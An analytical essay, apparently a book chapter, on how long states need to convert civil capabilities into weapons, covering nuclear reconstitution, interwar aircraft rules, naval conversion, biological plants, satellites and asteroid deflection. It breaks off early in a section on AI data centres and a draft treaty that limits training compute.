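Russia and the United States can both add warheads to their missiles, so if one begins, the other can follow. Some writers on disarmament find this reassuring and argue that countries could give up nuclear weapons and still deter one another, if each could rebuild its arsenal soon after a rival started to. Analysts use "latency" to mean the ability to build a weapon within a known time without having built one. The warning-time criterion favours a long route to the bomb, whereas these writers want a short one, provided every rival has it too.

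### Deterrence without assembled weapons

Lilienthal's consultants had the idea first, when they proposed spreading nuclear plants among nations so that no country could gain much by seizing its own. The American journalist Jonathan Schell revived it in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without waiting for a world government, while accepting that nobody can unlearn how to make them. His treaty would ban the weapons but let countries keep the means of making them in a defined state of readiness. If one country rearmed, the others would too, and the balance of terror would return with nobody better off. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the history of the idea. Ford, a former American envoy on non-proliferation, is sceptical of it but thinks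 it useful for making cuts short of abolition safer.

In the 1990s the political scientist Michael Mazarr proposed "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which countries would keep their missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, but in separate pieces. Proposals of this kind differ in what countries would keep and therefore in how fast they could rearm.

| Proposal | What countries keep | Time to rearm |
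|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's consultants, 1946 | Internationally run plants on their soil | A year or more for a useful arsenal |
| Schell, 1984 | Factories and plans, but no weapons | Weeks, or months to years |
| RAND analysts, 1993 | A few weapons and the means to make more | Months for many hundreds, perhaps 2,000 |
| Mazarr, 1997 | Weapons in pieces | Days or weeks for a few dozen |

Readers of Schell disagree about how long he thought rearmament would take. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, cites him for rearmament "in a matter of weeks". McFarlane (1984), in a review of *The Abolition*, describes a gap of months, if not years, once all the weapons have been taken apart.

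A single figure for the time needed to produce weapons is too crude a measure. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether India, which had exploded one device, "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and said that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He later wrote that a useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce by what date (Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*).

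### What the argument for stability assumes

The argument concerns a government that is tempted to cheat, and it needs all of these claims to be true:

1. Its rivals can rearm too.
2. They will notice that it has started.
3. They will decide to follow.
4. They can finish before it makes use of its lead.
5. It wants the bomb only for the advantage of having it when others don't.

Former nuclear powers could certainly rearm, but noticing that a rival has begun is harder. Fetter points out that several warheads would fit in an ordinary garage. In 1992 the CIA estimated Russia's stockpile at 30,000, give or take 5,000. Fetter also put the uncertainty in how much bomb material a country has produced at about 5 per cent. In the mid-1990s, that was enough for some 5,000 weapons for the United States or Russia, 100 for Britain, France or China, and five for India or Israel. Schelling thought a bomb's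 worth of plutonium would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it could hide some.

Governments might also go to great lengths to avoid finding a violation if the finding obliged them to rearm. David Kay, whose argument Ford reports, feared this and recalled that Allied inspectors ignored German violations after the First World War. An American president might also hesitate to restart production because doing so could set off rearmament around the world.

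The claim about motives is the weakest. A country that fears a neighbour's tanks may want a nuclear bomb even if the neighbour then builds one too. The political scientist Charles Glaser gives the example of Pakistan, which might feel safer if both it and India had nuclear weapons than if neither did. If so, the threat of Indian rearmament would not deter it.

### A race between two countries

Whether rivals can finish in time is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that countries A and B have both disarmed and A secretly starts to rearm. R(A) and R(B) are the times they need to produce a first bomb, and D(B) is how long B takes to notice. If B starts as soon as it notices, A has the bomb to itself for

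**lead = D(B) + R(B) − R(A).**

If the result is negative, B finishes first. Suppose also that each country can make ten bombs a month once production begins, and that ten would be enough to destroy the other's bomb plants. A lead of one month would then win the race. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Time to rearm | Time to notice the other | If A starts first | If B starts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
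| Evenly matched | A: 6 months; B: 6 months | A: 2 weeks; B: 2 weeks | A leads by 2 weeks | B leads by 2 weeks |
| B has poor intelligence | A: 6 months; B: 6 months | A: 2 weeks; B: 3 months | A leads by 3 months | B leads by 2 weeks |
| A rearms faster | A: 2 months; B: 8 months | A: 2 weeks; B: 2 weeks | A leads by 6½ months | A leads by 5½ months |

When the two sides are evenly matched, neither gains by rearming first, because a two-week lead is too short to win. As in the strategic balance of 1946, only the delay before the other side responds matters, whether rearming takes six weeks or six years.

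If B has poor intelligence, A can win by moving first. B can't win that way, but moving first would keep it from falling three months behind. In a crisis B therefore has good reason to start rearming as a precaution. A would notice within two weeks and start as well, and both would end up with bombs that neither had planned to build.

If A rearms much faster than B, A wins the race no matter who starts it. Even if B noticed immediately, A would still finish six months ahead, so better inspection can't close the gap. B would have to rearm faster, get A to accept limits that slow it down, or hide its own work for six months just to finish at the same time.

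B could also make its plants harder to destroy. If it spread them over a hundred sites, A would need a hundred bombs, which would take ten months, and no lead in the table is that long. Almost everyone who has examined these schemes insists on such protection. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think deep tunnels could provide it. Ford doubts this, because everything needed to rearm would have to survive, including the stores of material, the factories, the missiles and the communications between them. An attacker could stop rearmament by disabling any one of these, whereas it would have to find and destroy a missile already at sea or the submarine carrying it. The attacker might not need nuclear weapons either, as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 showed.

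Missile defences could help by blocking the few weapons a cheater would have at first, as Schell and others have proposed. But if the cheater has the defences, its victim must build more bombs before it can retaliate, which lengthens the cheater's lead.

The usual advice is to make the route back to weapons long, because in an open race this leaves more time for diplomacy before anyone has a bomb. Some analysts, whom Fetter cites, have therefore recommended banning all nuclear activity, civilian as well as military. But a short route is safer if a state has hidden some bombs. Suppose A secretly kept its last ten. Once A reveals them, its monopoly lasts until B rearms, which takes six months in the evenly matched case, or perhaps two weeks if B has a virtual arsenal of the kind Mazarr describes. The choice between a long and a short route depends on how sure inspectors can be that nobody has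 kept any bombs, and with a 5 per cent uncertainty about past production they can't be very sure.

### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling's objection starts with a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but within six years one of the countries at war had invented, built and used them. In a disarmed world, countries would already know how to build them. Every responsible government would have to assume that its enemies would rearm as soon as war looked likely, so a dozen or more countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and target lists of one another's nuclear sites. The first to rearm could bomb its enemy's plants, or demand that the enemy admit inspectors and surrender. "It would be a nervous world", Schelling concluded. He thought rivals could avoid this outcome by agreeing to rearm together, under inspection, up to small arsenals sufficient for deterrence.

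Critics of virtual arsenals often compare this with the summer of 1914, when Germany believed it had to attack before Russia finished mobilising. Mazarr replied that countries would be very unlikely to adopt plans for firing their weapons as fast as they assembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing, because the situation itself would create the temptation to strike first, whatever plans countries had adopted. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that a race would become more stable once each side had a few weapons ready. Ford points out that this amounts to conceding that ready weapons are more stable than dismantled ones.

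Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objects that Schelling assumes governments in a major crisis would find nuclear weapons irresistible. Schelling's own list of wars gives this objection some support. He counts about eight in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the failed American war in Vietnam and the failed Soviet war in Afghanistan. But neither power was fighting for its survival. A government losing a war at home, with an enemy months from a bomb, would be under much more pressure.

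Glaser explains when Schelling's fear is justified. He lists four conditions for a stable disarmed world: rivals must be able to rearm at the same rate, that rate should be slow, detection should be quick, and the means of rearming must survive an attack. A slow rate matters because it limits how many bombs a country can build during its lead. If A made one bomb a month instead of ten, its three-month lead over a poorly informed B would yield three bombs, too few to destroy B's plants.

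Glaser thinks countries would find these conditions very hard to meet. They would have to coordinate their civil nuclear industries, open every relevant site to inspectors, and limit any conventional forces that threatened the means of rearming. He adds that countries friendly enough to accept all this would hardly need it, because they would already be in little danger of fighting one another. Schell takes up the same difficulty in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, and asks whether abolition could include rivals and even enemies. Glaser prefers small arsenals, of a few hundred weapons or fewer, because a hidden bomb or a head start matters much less to a country that still has some weapons an enemy can't destroy.

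Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, is more hopeful. The possibility of rearmament could cause a race, but it could also restrain every country, since each would know that others might follow. The great powers would also punish cheating more firmly, because they could no longer rely on their own arsenals to deter the cheater. The British strategist Michael Quinlan had objected that this kind of deterrence needs more wisdom than anyone should count on. Sagan replies that a world of many nuclear arsenals needs even more. But he concedes that former nuclear powers would be "more latent" than other countries because of their experience. The real world would therefore be less like the evenly matched case than the one in which A rearms faster, where Schelling's objection is strongest.

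### What latency has done so far

No group of rivals has ever disarmed while keeping the means to rearm, so the evidence comes from countries that were latent in a world where others had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan came closest to Schell's arrangement. In 1993 the director of the CIA, James Woolsey, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. India tested weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed 17 days later. India's lead was too short to be useful, as Schell would have predicted. But the restraint had broken down, and a year later the two openly armed countries fought a limited war at Kargil in Kashmir.

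*Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, presents a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants worldwide from 1939 to 2012. Of the 31 countries they counted that had developed the capacity to make bomb material, known as nuclear latency, only ten went on to build a bomb. They also found that latent countries were less likely to become targets in military disputes. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found few reliable security benefits and stressed the costs, such as pressure from other governments. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), concludes that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase a country's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

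These statistics may not isolate the effect of owning an enrichment plant, because countries that can afford one tend to be rich and well armed, and many have powerful allies. Any of these advantages might explain why others leave them alone. Owning a plant is also a poor measure of how many weeks or years a country is from a weapon, which is what matters in a race.

Tristan Volpe studied latency as a bargaining tool in *Leveraging Latency* (2023). A government that wants concessions must threaten to build a bomb and also promise not to if it gets its way. Other governments won't believe the threat if it has too little nuclear technology, or the promise if it has too much. Volpe therefore expects bargaining to work best somewhere in between. Iran's attempt to win sanctions relief by shortening its breakout time ran into trouble at the upper end of this range, where other governments had less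 and less reason to trust it to hold back.

Allies can use latency more quietly. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. Japan's foreign minister then said his country was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons, citing her assurances about the alliance. Ford calls this "proto-deterrence" because worry that Japan could build a bomb made Washington keener to promise protection.

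South Korea may now move closer to Japan's position. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, after decades of opposing both. North Korea already has bombs, so its rearmament time is zero, and if the American security guarantee ever failed, the South would be exposed until it built its own. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would shorten that period, but they would also give the North a reason to attack them in a crisis and give China and Japan less warning of a South Korean bomb. Getting rid of nuclear weapons would not end this kind of rivalry, and a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida discusses abolition under the heading "Disarmed Competition".

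### One country's warning time or a comparison?

The formula for the lead is the warning-time criterion in another form. A's warning time is R(A) − D(B), so

**lead = R(B) − A's warning time.**

If B can respond only by rearming, its response time is R(B), and A's lead is how late that response comes. The one-year rule for Iran could be based on Iran's warning time alone because the countries expected to respond already had air forces and nuclear weapons, so what more they could build made little difference. If two rivals would both have to convert, a year's warning is reassuring when the other side needs ten months but alarming when it needs three years. Warning time then has to be compared between the two rivals, in both directions.

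No pair of such rivals can pass the strict test. Adding A's lead when A starts first to B's lead when B starts first cancels out the rearmament times and leaves

**D(A) + D(B),**

the sum of the two detection delays. Unless both countries notice everything at once, at least one of them would gain a lead by starting first. The practical test is whether that lead is shorter than the time needed to exploit it. Governments can improve their chances of passing by detecting rearmament sooner, keeping rearmament times similar, and spreading out the plants that an attacker would have to destroy. With nine nuclear-armed countries, they would have to check 72 such leads, one for each country against each of the other eight, and a new enrichment plant in any of the nine could change sixteen of them.

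## Technologies that change use quickly: civil aircraft, biological plants and spacecraft

Even the fastest nuclear schemes left days or weeks between a decision to rearm and a usable arsenal. In the 1920s many people in Britain and France thought that an airliner could become a bomber in hours. If so, even perfect inspection would give only hours of warning, while the threatened country would need months or years to build up its defences. Governments spent more than ten years looking for another way to keep civil aviation peaceful. Vaccine plants and some spacecraft have since raised a similar problem.

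### The airliner as a bomber

P. R. C. Groves, a British officer who had helped to monitor German air disarmament, wrote in The Times in March 1922 that an aeroplane able to carry passengers could carry the same weight of bombs just as far and just as fast. This was plausible because many early airliners were surplus bombers, and one British bomber, the Handley Page Hyderabad, had begun as an airliner. The historian Brett Holman explains on his blog Airminded (2006) that the idea frightened people because they thought nothing could stop bombers and an aggressor could add hundreds of them to its air force almost overnight.

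Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". According to Airminded's *World police for world peace* (2009), he spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, though without much hope.

### The nine rules for German aircraft

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to have an air force but allowed it civil airlines, so the Allies had to tell the two apart. At first they stopped production. The treaty banned aircraft manufacture for six months, and the Allies extended the ban until May 1922 because Germany had not handed over all its warplanes. *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German aircraft registration, reports that the Allies released only 145 former military aircraft for civil use. One Bavarian company,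 which had to give up its fleet, rebuilt a twin-engined warplane as an eight-seat airliner and hoped to persuade the inspectors to accept it afterwards. The inspectors saw it on its test flight, destroyed it and closed the firm.

The inspectors had some reason to be strict. The German army had no aircraft of its own, so it borrowed airliners for courier and observation flights and regularly received lists of their locations.

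In May 1922 Germany accepted nine rules for distinguishing civil aircraft from military ones. A newspaper summary from that July, Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, lists most of their contents. (Papers Past is a New Zealand newspaper archive.) The Allies would treat an aeroplane as military, and therefore forbidden, if it

- could fly without a pilot or had fittings for weapons;
- could climb above 4,000 metres;
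- flew faster than 170 km/h;
- carried more than a set amount of fuel, or a load of more than 600 kg.

Germany had to limit the volume of its airships, register its aircraft factories, aeroplanes and pilots, and stock no more spare engines and parts than its civil fleet needed.

Most of these rules worked by making a converted aircraft a poor bomber. A mechanic could still fit bomb racks to a legal aircraft just as quickly, but the load limit included the crew and instruments, so an aircraft with two men aboard could carry only about 400 kg of bombs, and its low speed made it easy to shoot down. By limiting the aircraft available to convert, the Allies lengthened the conversion time, because Germany would have had to spend years designing and building different aircraft to get a useful bomber force.

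This works only while the limits stay below what a good bomber needs and above what a good airliner needs, and aircraft were improving fast. The Allies were supposed to review the rules every two years. Germany asked for changes in March 1924, and in June 1925 the Allies raised the speed limit to 180 km/h and the load to 900 kg, according to *German aviation restrictions* in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Vocke considers these changes slight and writes that the rules kept new German designs far behind foreign airliners. In 1922, according to a report in Papers Past, the director of the German manufacturers' association had complained that there was not yet a sharp line between civil and military aircraft and that the rules would encourage dangerous machines.

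German firms also moved abroad. In the 1922 newspaper summary, the French under-secretary for air, Laurent Eynac, called German construction in Holland, Switzerland and Spain a "delicate point". Vocke reports that by 1925, German aircraft that broke the rules were flying inside Germany under Swedish, Swiss or Italian registration.

The Allies gave up the technical rules in May 1926. The replacement agreement, summarised in the US State Department's *Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, instead allowed no more than 36 members of the German army and navy to hold pilot's licences for six years. This was sensible because military flying takes long training, but Germany could evade this limit too. German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union until 1933. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force.

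### The Geneva conference of 1932

According to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*, the rules were later a basis for the study of civil and military aviation that preceded the world disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. This time the delegates wanted limits for all countries, and some wanted to abolish bombers.

Cutting or abolishing air forces makes convertible airliners a greater threat. Burchall (1935), in *Civil Aviation and Bombing*, estimated that Germany had perhaps 300 modern transport aircraft, when the usual standard of parity between Britain, France and Germany was 1,500 military aircraft. If each country has 1,500 warplanes, converting 300 airliners adds a fifth to one side's strength. If each has cut its air force to 100, the same 300 airliners quadruple it. Similarly, a few hidden bombs would matter more in a world without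 nuclear arsenals.

Delegations disagreed about how much work a conversion needed. The French held in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals on the Internationalisation* (1932) that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough. The conference's Air Commission went further in its report, in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1932), and found that any aircraft could endanger civilians "without alterations of any kind", which implied a conversion time of zero. Bulgaria replied that a country with no air force would find it very hard to use its airliners in war, because it had no trained crews. The Soviet delegation didn't regard civil aircraft as weapons at all. Each position suited the country that held it. France had a large air force and feared German airliners, while the peace treaties had left Bulgaria without one.

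The commission also couldn't agree on how to measure an aircraft's military potential. Eighteen delegations wanted to use only its empty weight, which is easy to check. Twenty-one wanted to add engine power and wing area, because a stronger engine lets an aircraft of the same weight carry a bigger load. The first group answered that owners could easily change the engine, and that nobody had a satisfactory definition of horsepower. Negotiators faced the same choice decades later with Iran's centrifuges, and chose a number they could count over an output that operators could change.

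Counting all civil aircraft would have been misleading. In the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires concerning the Organisation of National Civilian* (1932), the United States reported 10,673 civil aeroplanes, seven times Burchall's figure for military parity. But of the 7,305 it could classify by type, 4,676 were landplanes with open cockpits and at most three seats. Fewer than a thousand had a closed cabin and room for more than four or five people, and air transport companies owned only 561.

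### Proposals to internationalise civil aviation

France proposed that International Air Transport Unions, each covering a large part of the globe, should own every transport aircraft above a certain weight. It left the weight unspecified and conceded that a limit on engine power might also be necessary. International companies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member countries, and the unions would divide orders for new aircraft among national factories. Members would promise never to requisition the aircraft, but the League of Nations could do so at any time.

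Lilienthal's consultants proposed the same remedy for atomic plants fourteen years later, but it would have given much less warning for aircraft. If a government seized an international enrichment plant, others would have a year or more before it had a useful arsenal. If it seized the international airliners on its aerodromes, they might have only a few hours. The French plan would have left the aerodromes as national property. International ownership of the aircraft could make the violation obvious without slowing the conversion. Safety would have depended on spreading the fleet so that no country could seize much of it, and on the League having aircraft to use against the offender.

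Some internationalists therefore wanted the League to take over air forces as well as airlines. They reasoned that if no warning would give governments enough time to assemble a response, a force had to be ready beforehand. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes British and American proposals for a world organisation that would enforce international law with its own air force.

In July 1932 the conference agreed in principle to abolish bombing from the air, on condition that members also agreed on measures to enforce the ban. These included an international regime for the larger civil aircraft (de Madariaga, 1932, *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*). The members never agreed on these measures. In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, called international control of civil aviation necessary, but the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected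 that his country's geography made it neither feasible nor desirable (Papers Past, *Regulation of Aviation*). The Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933 (Hansard, 1936). Two years later Eden told Parliament that he saw no use in pressing for new talks without a wider understanding first (Hansard, 1935).

Another obstacle besides the airliner problem was that Britain didn't want to give up the bombers it used to police its empire, as Holman notes.

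### What converted airliners were worth

Burchall, a squadron leader, argued that an airliner had the load and range to serve as a bomber. Navigation was no problem either, since good commercial pilots found their way through bad weather every day. Accurate bombing was harder because the pilot had to hold an exact speed, height and course over the target. Most civil pilots had little skill at this, but a training course could correct that. However, a converted airliner could not fight, and Burchall called it "suicidal" to send one up as an escort against real fighters.

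The Second World War confirmed the last point, since no country added a large fleet of converted airliners to its bombers. Holman thinks the main reason was commercial. Airlines want aircraft that are cheap to run, whereas air forces want to get in and out of a defended area quickly, and by the late 1930s most airliners were too slow to survive there. The German air force did bomb targets in Spain and Poland with Junkers 52 transports, a type that airlines also flew, but it had not taken these aircraft from civilian service.

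The Focke-Wulf Condor, a German airliner of 1937, came closest to a successful conversion. A strengthened military version was a serious threat to Allied ships from 1940, but its structure was still too weak for the role, and the fuselages of several aircraft broke on landing.

The experts at Geneva were mostly right about how quickly an airliner could be converted to carry bombs, but they measured the time to the wrong endpoint. Preparing an aircraft to bomb an undefended town may take hours, but building a force that can fight its way to a defended city takes years, because it needs faster aircraft and trained crews. The fear of conversion was reasonable in 1922, when civil and military aircraft were nearly the same, and became less so as their designs diverged. This extra safety came from an unplanned change in the technology, not from ten years of negotiation, and the change could have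 reduced safety instead.

### Merchant ships and naval guns

Negotiators had found a simpler rule for ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. A fast passenger liner could also carry guns, but firing a heavy gun strains the deck, so a shipyard has to strengthen the structure first. Article XIV, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, therefore forbade preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening decks for guns of up to 6 inches (152 mm) in calibre.

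The rule allowed liners but banned work that would shorten their conversion. If arming a liner hypothetically takes six months, including five months of structural work, an owner who does the structural work in peacetime cuts the conversion time to one month. The treaty makes that early work a violation, so it can trigger an alarm as soon as it starts, when all six months of work remain. A ban on preparations places little burden on honest owners, because a passenger ship has no other use for a reinforced gun deck. Aircraft had no comparable military-only feature to ban, since airlines also want range and lifting power.

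Quick conversions of the kind the 6-inch exception allowed could achieve little at sea. Britain requisitioned the liner Rawalpindi in August 1939, after the treaty had lapsed, and had it in service with old 6-inch guns by October. In November two German battleships sank it within an hour. Britain could arm a liner in weeks, but conversion could not give it a battleship's armour and heavy guns, which took years to build.

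### Biological plants

Plants that make vaccines, antibiotics or animal feed by fermentation grow microbes in steel tanks, as do plants that make biological weapons, and much of the equipment is the same. Because microbes reproduce, a government can keep a tiny sample and grow the rest when it wants it. There is therefore no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, and inspectors can't weigh the stock every three months and look for a missing 8 kg. There is also no step like enrichment, which needs large and specialised machinery.

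The Soviet Union completed the slow part of converting its biological plants to military use during peacetime, which the naval treaty had forbidden states to do with liners. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants made legal products in peacetime and kept capacity in reserve for war. The one at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could in theory have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order from Moscow.

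Other governments were slow to find out. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme had operated behind this cover for about fifteen years.

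Iraq's plant at Al Hakam was much smaller but just as hard to identify. Iraq began building it in 1988 and was producing biological weapons agents there the next year. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors with unusually strong powers visited the site, and Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. The inspectors grew suspicious partly because Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing microbes, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made weapons agents, and the inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996. Iraq had taken about a year to build the plant and start production, but getting an admission took four years, even though the country had been defeated and was under sanctions.

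The convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its negotiators doubted that inspection could work, and many governments thought germ weapons had little military value anyway. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and defensive research. The first half of that argument is a claim about warning time. If a lawful plant can change its product between visits and clean its tanks before the next one, a clean report is weak evidence. Supporters replied that visits would at least make cheating riskier, which is also the IAEA's defence of its loose detection goals. (The chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary factories on the same reasoning.)

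More reassuringly, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that making these weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working together and can't get from written instructions. Stepnogorsk's staff needed several years to make their process work, even though they had the recipe and specialists from an existing military plant. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody, partly because it was a harmless vaccine strain.

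This is good evidence that a first programme takes years, whatever equipment it buys, but much weaker evidence about a state that has already spent those years and kept its team together. The learning also gives warning only if outsiders notice it, and scientists can gain much of the experience in lawful vaccine work. The Allies faced the same difficulty in 1926, when they tried to limit Germany's military pilots.

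### Satellites that can approach others

Some satellites can manoeuvre close to another satellite and inspect, refuel or move it. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with a communications satellite that was running out of fuel and took over its steering. In 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of its orbit. Either could presumably have done the same to someone else's working satellite. Only the commands would have to change, so the conversion time is close to zero.

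What warning there is comes from distance. In early 2020 a Russian satellite followed an American reconnaissance satellite, at times within about 160 km. If we ignore the curved paths that orbits impose, a craft closing at 10 metres per second would cover that distance in

**160,000 / 10 = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.**

A spacecraft starting 1,000 km away would need more than a day to arrive. A rule that kept such craft at a distance would therefore create warning time, much as a limit on uranium stocks does, and any closer approach without permission would be the warning sign.

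Crowded orbits make it difficult to set exclusion zones around satellites. Many communications satellites sit in a single ring above the equator, often only a tenth of a degree, or about 74 km, from their neighbours. A 160 km exclusion zone would put these ordinary neighbours in violation. A rule could instead require operators to announce close approaches in advance, so that an unannounced one would stand out. Even then, a few hours' warning would be enough to move a satellite out of the way but not to negotiate, so its owner would have to plan the response beforehand.

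### Asteroid deflection

In September 2022 NASA tested a way of protecting the Earth from asteroids by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, at 22,000 km/h. The impact slightly changed the asteroid's orbit. Anyone who can deflect asteroids this way might also be able to send one towards the Earth.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised this danger in 1994. *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (Deudney, 2023) summarises their "deflection dilemma": they thought people were more likely to misuse the technology than to need it against a natural asteroid, and they wanted to delay testing, deployment and even the search for asteroids. Misuse could plausibly be the greater risk because large impacts are so rare. If a kilometre-wide asteroid strikes about once in 500,000 years, a yearly chance of misuse of one in 100,000 would be five times the chance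 of an impact. But nobody can measure the chance of misuse, and Sagan and Ostro had to rely on scenarios of mad dictators and terrorists.

Deudney, a political scientist, argues that protection, mining and attack all need the same technique and differ mainly in what the user intends. But he thinks countries on Earth would have little reason to use it on one another, since a large impact would wreck the attacker's climate too. He worries about a later time when people living on Mars or the asteroids could bombard a planet they don't live on.

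Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids would make poor weapons even then, because they are indiscriminate, hard to hide, usable only once and slow. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, which is exceptionally fast for an asteroid, one would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The article quotes a RAND study which found that an attacker would need "months after a decision" at best. An attack with a large asteroid would probably take years, because a small push needs time to build up into a large change of course.

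The criterion has so far counted only the time until a weapon is ready. For an asteroid, the flight matters more:

**time to act = conversion time + travel time − detection delay.**

A bomber takes a few hours to reach its target. A spacecraft already in place to deflect an asteroid may need no time for conversion, but governments could still have years of warning before the asteroid hits.

They would also have an easier task than the attacker, because the attacker must hit the Earth and they need only make the asteroid miss. A rough rule for a push along the orbit is

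**shift in position ≈ 3 × change in speed × time.**

Suppose that an asteroid would pass the Earth at the distance of the Moon, 384,000 km, in ten years' time. To bring it onto the Earth, the attacker must change its speed by about 40 centimetres per second. Others notice after five years, then take two years to build a spacecraft and one to fly it there, which leaves two years for their own push to take effect. To turn a direct hit into a near miss, they must shift the asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. That takes a little over 3 centimetres per second, about a twelfth of the attacker's push. (The Earth's gravity makes the real figure somewhat higher.)

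This calculation assumes that somebody is watching and can launch in time. Founders Pledge expects both sides to know about any asteroid large enough for a destructive attack. That is reasonable for kilometre-wide asteroids, most of which astronomers have catalogued, but much less so for smaller ones. Deudney cites an estimate that the inner solar system contains 300,000 asteroids about as large as the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, nearly all undiscovered. An attacker who found one first might disguise the deflection as a mining mission. The attacker would still have to hit a particular city or region, which is far harder than hitting the Earth. Founders Pledge is probably right that anyone with that ability would have cheaper ways to kill people.

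Sagan and Ostro's remedy looks weaker in this light. Delaying the search for asteroids would deny attackers a list of potential weapons, but it would also lengthen everyone's detection delay, and without deflection technology nobody could push an asteroid back. Deudney proposes that the leading space powers carry out all tests together, which would keep the means of defence and make a secret programme easier to notice. Founders Pledge mentions similar rules, such as publishing planned deflection paths, but would rather fund general arms control than efforts against this one threat.

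### Slow conversion, slow effect, or neither

The time to respond can come from a slow conversion or from a slow effect, and some technologies offer neither.

| Where the time comes from | Examples | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow conversion | Arming an unprepared liner; replacing Germany's slow airliners with bombers | Ban preparations and watch the slow step |
| Slow effect | A deflected asteroid | Publish trajectories and keep the means to push back |
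| Neither | An airliner near an undefended city; a germ plant on standby; a satellite beside its target | International ownership, or defence |

A remedy that works for one technology can fail badly for another. Publishing every airliner's position would have done little to protect a city an hour's flight away, but publishing an asteroid's path may solve most of the problem. A ban on preparations would have worked against the Soviet reserve lines if anyone could have detected them, but it wouldn't work against a servicing satellite, which needs no preparation beyond its lawful work.

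International ownership suits things that are few, large and easy to count. Airliners in 1932 nearly fit that description, and France could at least write a plan for internationalizing them. This kind of ownership doesn't suit laboratories and fermentation plants, because there are thousands of them, no international body could run them all, and a government could build another in a year.

The remaining option is defence, which has to be ready before the conversion starts. In 1940 Britain defended itself against bombers with a chain of radar stations and squadrons of fast fighters that it had spent about five years building. For biological weapons, the equivalents are disease surveillance and stocks of drugs and vaccines. These defences can use the delay between exposure and symptoms, which does not depend on a treaty. Inhaled anthrax usually takes several days to cause symptoms, and antibiotics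 work best if people get them before then.

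## AI: data centres and trained models

Data centres and trained AI models can both be converted quickly to new uses. An operator can switch a data centre from running a public chatbot to training a more powerful model that a treaty forbids, but this takes thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can try to count. An army can adopt a trained model that writes software or steers a survey drone, and converting it may take only new instructions.

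An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer questions, called inference, takes far less computing per answer than training does, but the same chips can do both. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so people who draft AI treaties use training compute as a stand-in for danger.

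### How fast a data centre can break a training limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears human extinction if anyone builds AI much smarter than people before researchers know how to control it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which sets these limits:

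- Training runs below 10^22 operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) need no approval.
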